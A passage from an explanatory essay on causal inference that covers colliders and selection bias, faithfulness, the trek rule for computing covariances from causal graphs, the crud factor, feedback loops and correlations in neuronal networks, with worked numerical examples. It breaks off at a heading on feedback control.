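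A collider leaves the opposite pattern. Its end variables are independent, but they become correlated when we hold the middle one fixed. Methods for discovering causes from data look for this pattern. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines present in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*.

The algorithm starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It then deletes the line between any two that are independent, either outright or when some other variables are held fixed. Suppose the remaining lines join X to M and M to Y, but not X to Y. If X and Y can be made independent without holding M fixed, M is a collider, and the algorithm turns both lines into arrows into M.

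With perfect knowledge of the troupe's probabilities, this method would recover the six lines of the graph. The food and the shift are independent without conditioning on anything, and lines join both to the leading lady's illness, so arrows run from both into her illness. Her illness is not a collider between the food and her absence, so an arrow runs from her illness to her absence. The line between the shift and her absence must also point to her absence, because an arrow in the other direction would create a loop.

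That leaves the lines connecting the food to the fridge and to the leading man's illness. We know only that the food is not a collider between them, so three arrangements remain. The probabilities alone don't rule out that the leading man's illness tainted the food and the food broke the fridge. If we also know that the fridge broke before the food went bad, the arrows must run from the fridge to the food and from the food to the illness.

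Even the collider pattern is less conclusive if the graph may omit some common causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same pattern appears if one unmeasured variable affects X and M and another affects M and Y. We can still conclude that M causes neither X nor Y, but not that either of them causes M.

### How selection creates a correlation

A collider can also be held fixed unintentionally. This happens whenever both variables affect which cases are recorded.

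If we toss two fair coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one head, three equally likely results remain: two heads, heads then tails, and tails then heads. Among these, if one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Each coin shows heads in two-thirds of the results and both do in one-third, so the covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9, and the correlation coefficient is −1/2.

The arithmetic of the common cause explains this result. Each coin shows heads in two-thirds of the tosses we keep and in none of those we discard. This difference contributes 3/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/12 to the covariance over all tosses. The coins are independent, so the total covariance is zero, and the covariance within the groups must contribute −1/12. Every discarded toss is two tails, so that group contributes nothing. The kept tosses make up three-quarters of the total and have a covariance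 of −1/9, so they contribute 3/4 × (−1/9) = −1/12.

The sign of the correlation depends on which cases we keep. If we keep only the tosses where the coins match, their correlation coefficient is 1.

Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) showed that hospital records can mislead in this way. A laboratory experimenter forms the groups before observing the effects, whereas a hospital investigator starts counting after the diseases have already had their effects. The resulting tables look the same but need different interpretations. According to Catalog of Bias, a website on errors in medical research, Berkson's example was gallbladder disease and diabetes.

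Suppose that diabetes and gallbladder disease are independent and that each affects 10,000 of a city's 100,000 people. Each disease independently puts a fifth of its sufferers in hospital, and other problems put a tenth of everyone there. The hospital then treats 424 people with both diseases, 2,520 with only gallbladder disease, 2,520 with only diabetes and 8,100 with neither. Gallbladder disease affects 14% of the diabetic patients but 24% of the others. Diabetes appears to protect against it only because patients without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is one such reason.

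*Healthcare utilization is a collider* uses a similar invented case, in which gout seems to protect against rheumatoid arthritis among patients at a rheumatology clinic.

More than thirty years after Berkson's article, Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reported a test on real data. He and his colleagues had interview data on 2,784 people from the general population, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. They measured the association between two conditions by relative odds, which is the number of people with both conditions times the number with neither, divided by the number with only the first times the number with only the second. The relative odds equal 1 when the conditions are independent.

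For respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement, the relative odds were 1.06 among everyone interviewed and 4.06 among those who had been in hospital. The association among hospital patients was positive because 29% of people with both diseases had been in hospital, compared with 7% to 10% of everyone else. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the relative odds fell from 1.89 to 0.37. That reversal is weak evidence, because only one hospital patient had both conditions, and two more such patients would have brought the figure to 1.1.

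The choice of comparison group can also reverse a result. Catalog of Bias describes two analyses of malaria and salmonella infection in children. The relative odds of malaria in children with salmonella were 0.4 when researchers compared them with uninfected children, and 1.9 when the comparison group was children with other bacterial infections.

*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) notes that selection bias, unlike chance error, would remain even in an infinite sample.

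Selection can also hide a correlation. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, imagines two rare diseases that only people with a Y chromosome can get. The diseases are correlated in the whole population but not among the patients of a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome, because its admissions policy holds the common cause fixed.

### Is selection an exception to the principle?

Price also gives an example that involves no causes. We can compare the decimal digits of π and e place by place and discard the places where both digits are odd. Among the first ten decimal places, this removes only the first, where the digits are 1 and 7. At every remaining place, if one digit is odd, the other is even. Assuming that odd and even digits are equally common and independent, this matches the coin example, with the same covariance of −1/9. Nothing causes the digits of π to be what they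 are, so the correlation has no common cause.

Price reports that the philosopher David Papineau lists correlations of this kind among the apparent exceptions to Reichenbach's principle. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) instead add selection to the principle as a fourth possible explanation of a correlation, alongside causation in either direction and a common cause.

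One can also say that selection lies outside the principle's scope, because the principle is about how causes affect probabilities. The coins are independent, and the correlation appears only after someone deletes some of the tosses from the list. Deleting cases can produce a correlation between almost any two things, even where there is no causation, as the digits show.

On this view, the causal Markov condition also holds. We can add a variable for whether a toss is kept, with an arrow into it from each coin. D-separation then correctly implies that the coins are independent, and it allows them to be correlated among the tosses we keep.

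People often do not know that their cases are selected. Chen and colleagues describe a mechanic who sees only cars that have failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose each fault independently affects one car in ten. Among the mechanic's cars, the battery is always flat if the starter works, but it is flat in only one in ten if the starter is broken. If she has never thought about the cars that don't come to her, she will apply Reichenbach's principle and look for a common cause that does not exist.

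The mistake may do her no harm, because Chen and colleagues prove that a model of her cars in which the two faults share an unobserved common cause can correctly predict the effects of repairs. With these numbers, 47% of her cars can start once the battery is charged. A model that treated the faults as independent would predict 90%, the correct figure for cars in general.

It seems best to place selection outside the scope of the principle, because the probabilities that the causes produce contain no unexplained correlation. But this makes the principle harder to apply, since we can't tell just by looking at a population whether it has been filtered. Someone with only a table of data is safer using the list of four explanations.

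Discovery methods face the same difficulty. *Towards Characterising Bayesian Network Models under Selection* (2018) warns that the PC algorithm is unsuitable for data with selection bias. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) looks for conclusions that hold in every graph compatible with the observed independences, including graphs with selection.

Price goes further and argues that the correlations between entangled particles are selection effects too.

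### Causes that leave no correlation

The causal Markov condition implies that certain variables are independent, but never that any are correlated. To derive correlations from a graph, researchers usually also assume **faithfulness**, which means that the only independences among the variables are those the graph implies. The PC algorithm relies on faithfulness whenever it deletes the line between two independent variables.

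Faithfulness can fail. A staircase lamp with one switch upstairs and one downstairs is often wired to be lit when the switches are in different positions, an operation that logicians call "exclusive or". Suppose that each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The lamp is then lit half the time whether the downstairs switch is up or down, so the two are uncorrelated even though the switch affects the lamp. The same is true of the upstairs switch.

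So the lamp is independent of each switch, even though flipping either switch always changes it. All three pairs of variables are independent, so the PC algorithm would delete every line. Yet the two switches together determine the lamp. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) shows that the pairs remain independent if a random fault sometimes reverses the result.

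Any two of the three variables determine the third, so someone who examined all three at once would find the connection but could not tell from the probabilities which one was the lamp.

All of this is consistent with Reichenbach's principle, which lets us infer causes from correlations but does not require every cause to produce one. But it makes the absence of a correlation weaker evidence about causes than the presence of one.

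The example depends on exact probabilities. If the upstairs switch were up 60% of the time, the lamp would be lit 60% of the time when the downstairs switch was down and 40% when it was up. *Graphical Causal Models* (2012) says that unfaithfulness requires "an elaborate conspiracy among the conditional distributions", which almost any change in them would destroy. If variables depend on each other linearly and we choose the strengths of the effects at random from a continuous range, the probability of exact unfaithfulness is zero.

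That is less reassuring than it sounds, because people build things like staircase lamps on purpose, and two routes from a cause to an effect can cancel each other out. A weak correlation can also look like none in a finite sample, and Marx and colleagues cite work showing that apparent violations are surprisingly common in such samples. They propose a weaker assumption that also covers how a variable depends on two others taken together, which would reveal the connection between the lamp and its switches.

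## Calculating a covariance from the graph

We can use d-separation to find which variables a graph makes independent, but not how strongly the others are correlated. If each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an independent remainder, we can calculate the size of every correlation from the arrows.

Take the barometer graph again, but let everything in it come in degrees: the air pressure, the barometer reading, the severity of the storm and the depth of the flood. Measure each as a deviation from its mean, and suppose that

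- pressure = e₁
- reading = 0.9 × pressure + e₂
- storm = −0.5 × pressure + e₃
- flood = 0.6 × storm + e₄

The number in front of each cause is the **weight** of its arrow. Each e is a **disturbance**, the part of a variable that its parents in the graph do not determine. The disturbances are independent of one another.

If we replace each cause with its own equation until only disturbances are left, the reading is 0.9e₁ + e₂ and the flood is −0.3e₁ + 0.6e₃ + e₄. Only e₁ appears in both, and its covariance with itself is its variance, so the covariance of the reading and the flood is 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.27 times the variance of e₁. The negative sign means that high readings tend to go with shallow floods.

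Matrices do this for any number of variables at once. Let X be the list of variables and e the list of disturbances. Let B be a table with the weight of the arrow from variable j to variable i in row i, column j, and zeros where there is no arrow. Then

X = BX + e, and so X = (I − B)⁻¹e,

where I is the identity matrix. The covariance matrix, which lists the covariance of every pair of variables, is

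(I − B)⁻¹ Ω (I − B)⁻ᵀ.

Here Ω is the covariance matrix of the disturbances, and the T means that we swap the rows and columns of the inverse. Drton (2016), in *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling*, connects this formula to the graph by expanding the inverse as a series:

(I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

Each entry of B² is the sum of the products of the weights along all directed routes of two arrows, each entry of B³ is the same sum for routes of three arrows, and so on. The B² entry for pressure and flood is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. If the graph has no loops, the series ends because no directed route can visit a variable twice.

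The covariance formula therefore pairs directed routes that start from the same disturbance, one leading to each variable. Each pair forms a **trek**, which goes against the arrows from one variable to a top and then along the arrows to the other. Either leg can be empty, so a directed chain from one variable to the other is also a trek. Under the **trek rule**, each trek contributes the product of its arrow weights and the variance of the disturbance at its top, and the covariance of two variables is the sum of these contributions over all treks between them.

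Some treks pass through the same variable on both legs. The storm and the flood are connected by the direct trek storm → flood, which contributes 0.6 times the variance of e₃ to their covariance, and by storm ← pressure → storm → flood, which contributes 0.15 times the variance of e₁. *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) also gives a simpler version of the rule, which counts only treks whose legs share nothing but the top variable, and multiplies by that variable's full variance. Only storm → flood then counts, so the covariance is 0.6 times the variance of the storm. The answer is the same because the storm's variance already includes the part that comes from pressure.

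The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed the simpler version, which he called path analysis. Zhao (2024), in *A matrix algebra for graphical statistical models*, traces it to papers Wright published in 1920 and 1934. Wright devised it for genetics, and economists and social scientists later adopted it under the name structural equation models.

The derivation also shows why a route through a collider adds nothing to the covariance. In the graph rain → wet grass ← sprinkler, the rain's disturbance reaches the grass but not the sprinkler, and the sprinkler's disturbance reaches the grass but not the rain. Rain and sprinkler would covary only if a single disturbance reached both.

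### Strong links, long chains and many weak causes

Standardising a variable means rescaling it to have mean 0 and variance 1. Covariances between standardised variables are correlation coefficients, and the variable at the top of every simple trek has variance 1. To find the correlation, we therefore multiply the weights along each simple trek between the two variables and add up the products. Wang (2019) proves the rule in this form in *Unifying Causal Models with Trek Rules*.

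| Connection between X and Y | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One common cause, weights 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A chain with the same weights | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A trek of four links, 0.7 each | 0.7⁴ | 0.24 |
| Twenty independent common parents, all weights 0.2 | 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Two independent common causes, weights (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.8) | 0.40 − 0.40 | 0 |

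The chain and the common cause imply the same independences, and here they also produce the same correlation. The four links likewise give a correlation of 0.24 whether they form a chain or include a fork.

Correlation weakens along a single trek, and Wang uses this to order variables. If A and C both lie on the only trek between X and Y, the one closer to X has the stronger correlation with X. A and C can be ordered this way even if no dataset includes both.

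With twenty common parents, X and Y are far more strongly correlated with each other than with any of their causes, which can't happen in a conjunctive fork. Each parent accounts for only 4% of the variance of X, but together they account for 80%. Holding one parent fixed would lower the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.79, and holding ten fixed would still leave it at 0.67.

In the last row, both common causes affect both variables, yet X and Y are uncorrelated because the two causes' contributions cancel, which is another failure of faithfulness. The correlation between X and Y is 0.77 when the second cause is held fixed and −0.77 when the first is held fixed. The cancellation is fragile. If the weight from the first cause to X were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the correlation would be −0.05.

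Routes can also add up misleadingly. Drton considers researchers who want to know whether smoking during pregnancy lowers a baby's birth weight. Unmeasured circumstances, such as poverty, may affect both. The researchers therefore also record the local tax on tobacco, which they assume affects birth weight only through smoking and has no connection with the unmeasured circumstances. The arrows, with invented weights for standardised variables, are:

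- tax → smoking (−0.3)
- smoking → birth weight (−0.2)
- circumstances → smoking (0.5)
- circumstances → birth weight (−0.4)

Two treks connect smoking and birth weight, and their correlation is −0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.4, twice the actual effect of smoking. Only one trek connects tax and birth weight, because the route through the circumstances collides at smoking. Their correlation is −0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.06. Dividing it by the correlation between tax and smoking, −0.3, gives −0.2, the effect of smoking, even though nobody measured the circumstances. But this works only if the graph is right to omit other arrows. If high-tax areas were also richer, another trek would connect tax and birth weight, and the answer would be wrong.

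### Relatives

In a family tree, the parents in the causal graph are actual parents. A person's additive genetic value for a trait, such as height, is the sum of the separate effects of the gene copies they carry. Each parent passes on a random half of their copies, so, measured from the mean,

child = ½ father + ½ mother + e,

where e depends on which halves the child happened to get. If the variance is the same in every generation, the weights are still ½ after standardising, and the correlations follow from counting treks.

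| Relatives | Treks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | one arrow | 1/2 |
| Full siblings | two arrows, through each of two parents | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| Half-siblings | two arrows, through one parent | 1/4 |
| First cousins | four arrows, through each of two grandparents | 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8 |

Double first cousins, whose parents are two siblings married to another two siblings, share all four grandparents. Their correlation is 4/16, the same as for half-siblings.

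Both parents together screen off one sibling from another, but one parent alone does not. Among families whose mothers have the same genetic value, full siblings still have a correlation of 1/3, because they share a father.

These fractions assume that couples are unrelated and no more alike than chance. If spouses' genetic values had a correlation of 0.2, two more routes would connect full siblings, one from the first child through the father and then the mother to the second child, and the other through the mother and then the father. Each would add ½ × 0.2 × ½ = 0.05, for a total of 0.6. The fractions also assume that e is independent for each child. Identical twins have the same e, so their genetic values have a correlation of 1.

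If relatives' environments are independent, their traits are less strongly correlated than their genetic values. If the arrow from genetic value to trait has a weight of 0.8, the correlation in the trait is 0.8 × ½ × 0.8 = 0.32 for full siblings and 0.08 for first cousins. But siblings usually grow up in the same home, which is another common cause and adds its own trek. An observed correlation of 0.32 between siblings therefore does not by itself show how much of it comes from genes.

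### Testing for the number of hidden causes

A hidden common cause is easier to test if it has to account for several correlations at once, and the trek rule gives one such test.

Suppose that a single hidden ability affects marks in algebra, physics, French and history, with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and that nothing else connects them. The correlations between the two science subjects and the other two are:

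| | French | History |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Physics | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The algebra row is 1.125 times the physics row because every trek from a science mark goes up to the ability, and the rest of the trek is the same for both subjects. So 0.63 × 0.48 equals 0.54 × 0.56, and the difference between the two products, which statisticians call a **tetrad**, is zero.

Now suppose a second hidden cause, such as good teaching, affects physics and history with weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Their correlation rises to 0.63. The two products are now 0.40 and 0.30, so a single hidden cause can no longer account for the table.

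The **rank** of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which we can build all the others by scaling and adding. The first table has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. If k hidden causes are the only connection between two groups of variables, the table of covariances between the groups has rank at most k. To test for one hidden cause, we need at least two variables in each group, and to test for two, we need at least three.

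Sullivant and colleagues proved a general theorem about such tables, which they call **trek separation**. For two groups of variables, A and B, one set of variables can block treks on the leg that leads to A, and another can block them on the leg that leads to B. If the two sets together block every trek between the groups, the rank of the table is at most the sum of the two sets' sizes. For almost all weights, the rank equals the smallest sum possible for such a pair of sets.

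Real samples almost never give tetrads of exactly zero, so researchers test whether a tetrad is further from zero than chance would explain. The program TETRAD uses these tests to infer the structure of models with hidden variables.

A rank above k rules out k hidden common causes as the only connection, but a rank of k does not show that there are k of them. The theorem counts bottlenecks, and a bottleneck need not be a common cause. If the hidden ability affected French and history only through reading speed, reading speed would be a bottleneck too. A variable can also count twice if it blocks some treks on one leg and some on the other.

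*Trek-Based Parameter Identification for Linear Causal Models With Arbitrarily Structured Latent Variables* (Sturma and Drton, 2025) extends trek separation to work out which effects researchers can calculate when some variables are hidden. In one example, the hidden variables include air pollution, measured through two gases, and inflammation, measured through three substances in the blood. With traffic density added as a cause of pollution, the covariances determine the size of pollution's effect on inflammation, but not its sign.

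### When almost everything is correlated

One cause with 20 effects produces 210 correlated pairs, but one variable causes the other in only 20 of them. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* conjectures that the number of correlations grows much faster than the number of causal relationships as causal networks grow, but acknowledges that it has no proof. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher on causal inference, replied that routes without colliders do far outnumber directed routes.

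That is true, but the conjecture is about pairs of variables, and many routes can connect one pair. The conjecture also fails for some networks. If we list the variables in order and draw an arrow from each one to all the later ones, the earlier variable in every pair causes the later one, however long the list is. The number of causal correlations therefore depends on the network's shape as well as its size.

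The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that practically every pair of variables in data on people is correlated, and he called this background correlation the "crud factor". In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he asks whether males and females could have exactly the same average score on some arbitrary trait, such as naming colours. Many genetic and environmental causes affect the score, and their averages and weights would have to balance perfectly. Treks of opposite sign partly cancel, but a correlation of exactly zero would usually take a coincidence. If the twenty common parents in the earlier example had effects of random sign, the typical correlation would be about 0.18 instead of 0.80.

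Meehl also reports unpublished data that he and David Lykken had analysed some twenty years earlier. In 1966, 57,000 Minnesota pupils in their last year of high school answered a questionnaire about their families, schools, plans and hobbies. Meehl and Lykken cross-tabulated all 105 pairs of 15 variables, and every pair had a statistically significant association, one too strong to put down to chance. Treating each hobby and school organisation as a separate variable gave them 45 variables and 990 pairs, 92% of which were significantly associated. The typical variable was associated with 41 of the other 44.

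Some of the associations are hard to explain. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist, and 67% of Lutherans from one synod sang or played an instrument, compared with 58% from another. Meehl insists that these are "facts about the world" and not sampling errors, and that they have a true causal explanation, however complicated. In Reichenbach's terms, they are correlations whose causes nobody has traced. Selection may also have contributed, since the survey missed anyone who had already left school.

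However, these figures show how common the correlations are, not how large. Among 57,000 people, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant. Meehl admits that nobody knew accurately how large the background correlations were on average. His evidence that they are not negligible includes typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between the clinical scales of a personality test, but those scales come from the same questionnaire, which can itself raise the correlations.

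He then imagines psychologists who pair theories with variables at random, in a field where the average correlation is 0.30. With 37 people in each of two groups, about one prediction in three would succeed, even though the theories had nothing to do with the variables.

Later figures are lower. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, looked for a minimum in two large samples from aggression research, and Ferguson has suggested that the background correlation is as high as 0.10 in some areas of psychology. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports a median of 0.13 among 198 correlations between tasks. No single number is likely to fit every field, because the background correlation depends on which variables people choose to measure.

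The same researchers describe the crud factor as the idea that correlations below 0.20 are "nothing but noise". In *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020), Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens object to this kind of use. They think psychologists often misunderstand the concept and find it a convenient way to dismiss results they don't want. They also question whether anyone can prove that the crud factor exists or estimate its size. Their criticism of the word "noise" is right on Meehl's account, since noise averages out in a large sample but these correlations do not.

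If almost every pair of variables is correlated, Reichenbach's principle applies almost everywhere, but a correlation is weak evidence for any particular causal explanation. One response is to compare a correlation with the usual background instead of with zero. The web page *The Crud Factor* gives a formula for this. Suppose background correlations typically deviate from zero by about 0.10, and a study of 10,000 people finds a correlation of 0.05. The probability of a correlation at least that large is less than one in a million under the usual test, which assumes a true correlation of zero, but about 0.6 against the background.

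A larger sample would hardly change the second figure, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same unremarkable correlation. If a direct causal link adds 0.10 to a background of that size, and half of all pairs have such a link, any rule based only on the correlation will misclassify at least 31% of pairs.

If a treatment is assigned at random, say by a coin toss, no other cause has an arrow into the treatment. Every trek from the treatment to the outcome then begins with an arrow out of the treatment, so any correlation between them, apart from chance, comes from the treatment's effect on the outcome.

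## Networks with loops and systems of interacting neighbours

Two cafés on the same street set their prices every Monday. Each looks at its own costs and at what the other charged the week before. If we measure everything as a deviation from the average, and prices have had time to settle,

- price A = 0.5 × price B + cost A
- price B = 0.5 × price A + cost B

The graph contains a loop because one arrow runs from A's price to B's and another runs back. A directed route can go round the loop any number of times, so infinitely many treks connect the two prices, and the trek rule gives an infinite series.

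To add it up, we can sort the treks by length. Let both weights be w, and let the two costs be independent with variance 1. Two treks between the prices have one arrow. Four have three arrows, because three arrows can divide between the two legs as 3 + 0, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 or 0 + 3. Six have five arrows, and so on. (Treks with an even number of arrows lead from a price back to itself and add to its variance.) The covariance is

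2w + 4w³ + 6w⁵ + … = 2w / (1 − w²)².

With w = 0.5, the first three terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.19, and the full series sums to 1.78. Each price has a variance of 2.22, so the correlation is 0.8. If only B watched A, the correlation would be 0.45. If each café instead moved its price in the opposite direction to the other's, with w = −0.5, every term would be negative and the correlation would be −0.8. *Local paths to global coherence* (Hu, Trousdale and colleagues, 2012) analyses a similar case in which two units inhibit each other. The longer treks contribute less to the covariance, but their contribution is spread over a wider range of time lags.

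The series converges only if an influence shrinks each time it goes round the loop, which happens here when w² is below 1. In a larger network with many overlapping loops, the **spectral radius** of the table of weights must be below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the table's eigenvalues, and it measures how fast a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes repeatedly through the network. Zhao shows that the trek rule holds for graphs with loops under this condition. Wright's shortcut, which multiplies by the full variance of the top variable, does not work for graphs with loops. It would give the cafés a covariance of 2.22.

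The matrix formula for the covariance can give a value even when the series diverges. With w = 2 it gives 0.44, but this value doesn't describe any actual prices, because each café would respond to a rise in the other's price by raising its own by twice as much, and prices would never settle.

### Redrawing a loop in time

The loop represents a process that takes weeks. If we give each price a separate variable for each week, arrows run from A's price in one week to B's in the next, and from B's to A's. The costs have arrows into every one of these variables. Arrows between prices never run back in time, so the graph has no loops.

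Suppose A's costs are one euro above average and B's are average:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Price B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Each week adds the routes that are one arrow longer, so the prices approach the sum of the series.

The causal Markov condition applies to the redrawn graph as usual. If we keep the loop, d-separation still identifies independences correctly in linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, but Zhao notes that it can fail for other kinds of relationships.

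Redrawing requires a choice of time step, and the data may not have been recorded at the right one. If the cafés react weekly but we record prices monthly, several rounds of reaction fall between records, and prices in the same month seem to act on each other.

The correlation also depends on how often costs change. If costs changed at random every week instead of staying fixed, the two prices in any one week would be uncorrelated. The correlation would appear between A's price in one week and B's in the next, or between their totals over long periods.

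### Patterns of connection between neurons

Neurons in the brain form networks full of loops. Hu, Trousdale and colleagues (2012) asked in *Motif Statistics and Spike Correlations in Neuronal Networks* how the wiring of such a network determines the average correlation between its cells. They used networks of 100 model neurons, each with a voltage that varies with its input and its own random noise. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, resets and sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to. The researchers adjusted the neurons to fire at the same rate, so that differences in correlation would come from the wiring.

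The simplest fact about the wiring is the probability p that one neuron connects to another. Hu and colleagues held p near 0.2 and varied how often three patterns of two connections occurred:

- **diverging**: one cell feeds two others
- **chain**: one cell feeds a second, which feeds a third
- **converging**: two cells feed the same third cell

The average correlation varied as much across 265 such networks as it did across purely random networks when p rose to about twice that level. So two networks with the same number of connections can differ greatly in how correlated their neurons are.

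If connections form independently, any two are both present with probability p², or 0.04. The excess frequency q of a pattern is the fraction of possible places where it occurs, minus p². In a network of N neurons, q for diverging patterns is the variance in the number of outgoing connections per neuron, divided by N². For converging patterns, q is the variance in the number of incoming connections, and for chains it is the covariance between the incoming and outgoing numbers, both also divided by N². A network therefore has extra diverging patterns if a few neurons send connections to many others, and extra chains if the neurons that receive the most connections also send the most.

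For identical neurons that all excite one another, the average covariance, as a multiple of an unconnected neuron's variance, is approximately

1/N + 2wp + 3Nw²p² + Nw²q(diverging) + 2Nw²q(chain).

Here w is the effect of one connection, which combines its strength with the receiving neuron's responsiveness. The terms are:

- 1/N comes from pairing each neuron with itself, since the average covers all N² entries in the covariance matrix.
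- 2wp comes from direct connections, which can run in either direction.
- 3Nw²p² comes from the treks of two arrows in a random network. There are N candidates for the third neuron and three arrangements, namely a chain in either direction or a shared input.
- The last two terms come from the excess patterns.

Chains count twice because a chain between two neurons can run in either direction. A shared input counts once because swapping the two neurons leaves it unchanged. Converging patterns don't appear because the cell that both neurons feed is a collider.

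Hu and colleagues fitted a linear relationship between the frequencies of the three patterns and the average correlation in 512 excitatory networks. The fit accounted for 80% of the variance in average correlation across networks (R² = 0.80). Chains had an especially strong effect and converging patterns a weak one. The correlations were calculated with the full matrix formula rather than measured from simulated firing, so the result shows how well the three frequencies summarise the wiring but does not test how well the formula describes neurons.

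### Longer routes, inhibition and clusters

The formula stops at two arrows. In a random network, the whole series is

(1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ + …) / N = 1 / [N(1 − x)²], where x = Npw.

The numbers 2, 3 and 4 count the ways to divide one, two or three arrows between the legs of a trek. If we leave out the initial 1, the terms for one and two arrows make up 92% of the total when x is 0.2 but only 43% when x is 0.6. Longer treks are individually weaker, but there are many more of them.

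Hu and colleagues therefore used the short patterns to estimate how often the longer ones occur. This gives

(1/N) × [1 + (Nw)²q(diverging)] / [1 − Nwp − (Nw)²q(chain)]².

A trek branches only once, at its top, but can contain many successive chains on both legs. The diverging frequency therefore only adds to the numerator, while the chain frequency reduces the denominator and can have a much larger effect.

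Connections from inhibitory neurons have negative weights, so the sign of a trek depends on how many of them it contains. The three patterns then divide into 20 types according to which cells are excitatory. Counting all the patterns together predicted little about the average correlation, but counting them by type and weighting the types did predict it. Surprisingly, a neuron that excites both an excitatory and an inhibitory cell can lower the average correlation among excitatory cells, possibly because the inhibitory cell passes on the shared signal with its sign reversed.

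With inhibition, the formula that stops at two arrows performed very poorly. Its R² was 0.33 for pairs of excitatory cells, 0.02 for mixed pairs and 0.0005 for inhibitory pairs, compared with 0.93, 0.88 and 0.87 for the improved version. The improved version also did well against simulated firing in the 265 networks, with R² values of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.79. This is the more demanding test because it checks the linear approximation as well as the pattern counts.

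Even the improved formula can fail when connections form clusters. In an extreme case with p = 0.2, about 45 of 100 neurons are all connected to one another and the other 55 have no connections. A route that enters the cluster never leaves it, so long routes are much more common than you would expect from the short patterns. In *Local paths to global coherence*, Hu and colleagues handled less extreme clusters by dividing the neurons into two groups. The connection probabilities within and between the groups were then enough to predict the average covariance. Without the division, they needed patterns of up to four or five connections.

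### Measured wiring

Short patterns are useful in practice because patterns involving many neurons are much harder to count in real tissue, as *From the statistics of connectivity to the statistics of spike times* (2017) points out. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2026) used data from simultaneous recordings of three to eight cells. Tests of more than 32,000 possible connections in the mouse visual cortex had found 2,767 connections, and another 363 came from human cortex. In the mouse data, every pattern of two connections was more common than it would be if connections formed independently. The most overrepresented pattern was a pair of neurons connected in both directions, which is the smallest loop between two cells.

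The same team analysed separate recordings of activity in live mice. Within periods of steady activity, the spread of the covariances was more than nine times their average. Many pairs can therefore have positive or negative covariances even when the average is near zero, and the 2012 formula predicts only the average. From the spread, the team inferred a spectral radius above 0.8 in 93% of these periods. If that is right, long routes matter a lot in the visual cortex.

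None of this tests the 2012 formula directly, because the wiring and the activity were measured in different experiments. The 2026 study did test a related prediction. Its wiring measurements implied that stronger inhibition should make the neurons' joint activity follow fewer independent patterns, and the recordings showed that tendency.

### Inferring connections from correlations

Researchers often want to infer a network's connections from its activity. Raw correlations are unreliable for this, especially in strongly coupled networks. In the random network above, again leaving out the initial 1, direct connections account for 71% of the average covariance when x is 0.2 and 23% when x is 0.6, with the rest coming from indirect routes.

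A common remedy is the **partial correlation**, which is the correlation between two variables when we hold all the others fixed. In a linear model, we can calculate it from the inverse of the covariance matrix. Zhao gives a formula for this inverse that also covers graphs with loops. If the disturbances are independent with variance 1, the entry for neurons i and j is

−(weight of i → j) − (weight of j → i) + the sum, over every neuron k that both feed, of (weight of i → k) × (weight of j → k).

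The partial correlation has the opposite sign to this entry. Chains and shared inputs no longer contribute, as intended. But converging patterns, which contribute nothing to the covariance, now affect the partial correlation, because holding every other neuron fixed also fixes the colliders.

Suppose two unconnected neurons each excite a third with a weight of 0.5, and there are no other connections. The partial correlation between the first two is −0.2, which looks like inhibition. If one of them also excites the other with a weight of 0.25, their partial correlation is zero and the connection is missed. This error grows with coupling strength. The term for one shared target is a tenth as large as the term for a direct connection if all weights are 0.1, and half as large if they are all 0.5.

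Partial correlations also have no direction. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs but could have 9,900 directed connections, so one number per pair cannot determine the wiring without further assumptions. The cafés' correlation would still be 0.8 if A ignored B and B responded to A with a weight of 1.33.

The order in which neurons fire supplies some of the missing information. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted a model to the firing times of 1,000 simulated neurons and misclassified fewer than 1% of connections under ideal conditions. Experiments on brains don't meet those conditions, because most of the neurons that drive the recorded ones go unrecorded and so can't be held fixed. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that common methods of allowing for such neurons typically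 bias the estimates. Selecting which influences to include before estimating their strengths reduces this bias.

### Feedback control

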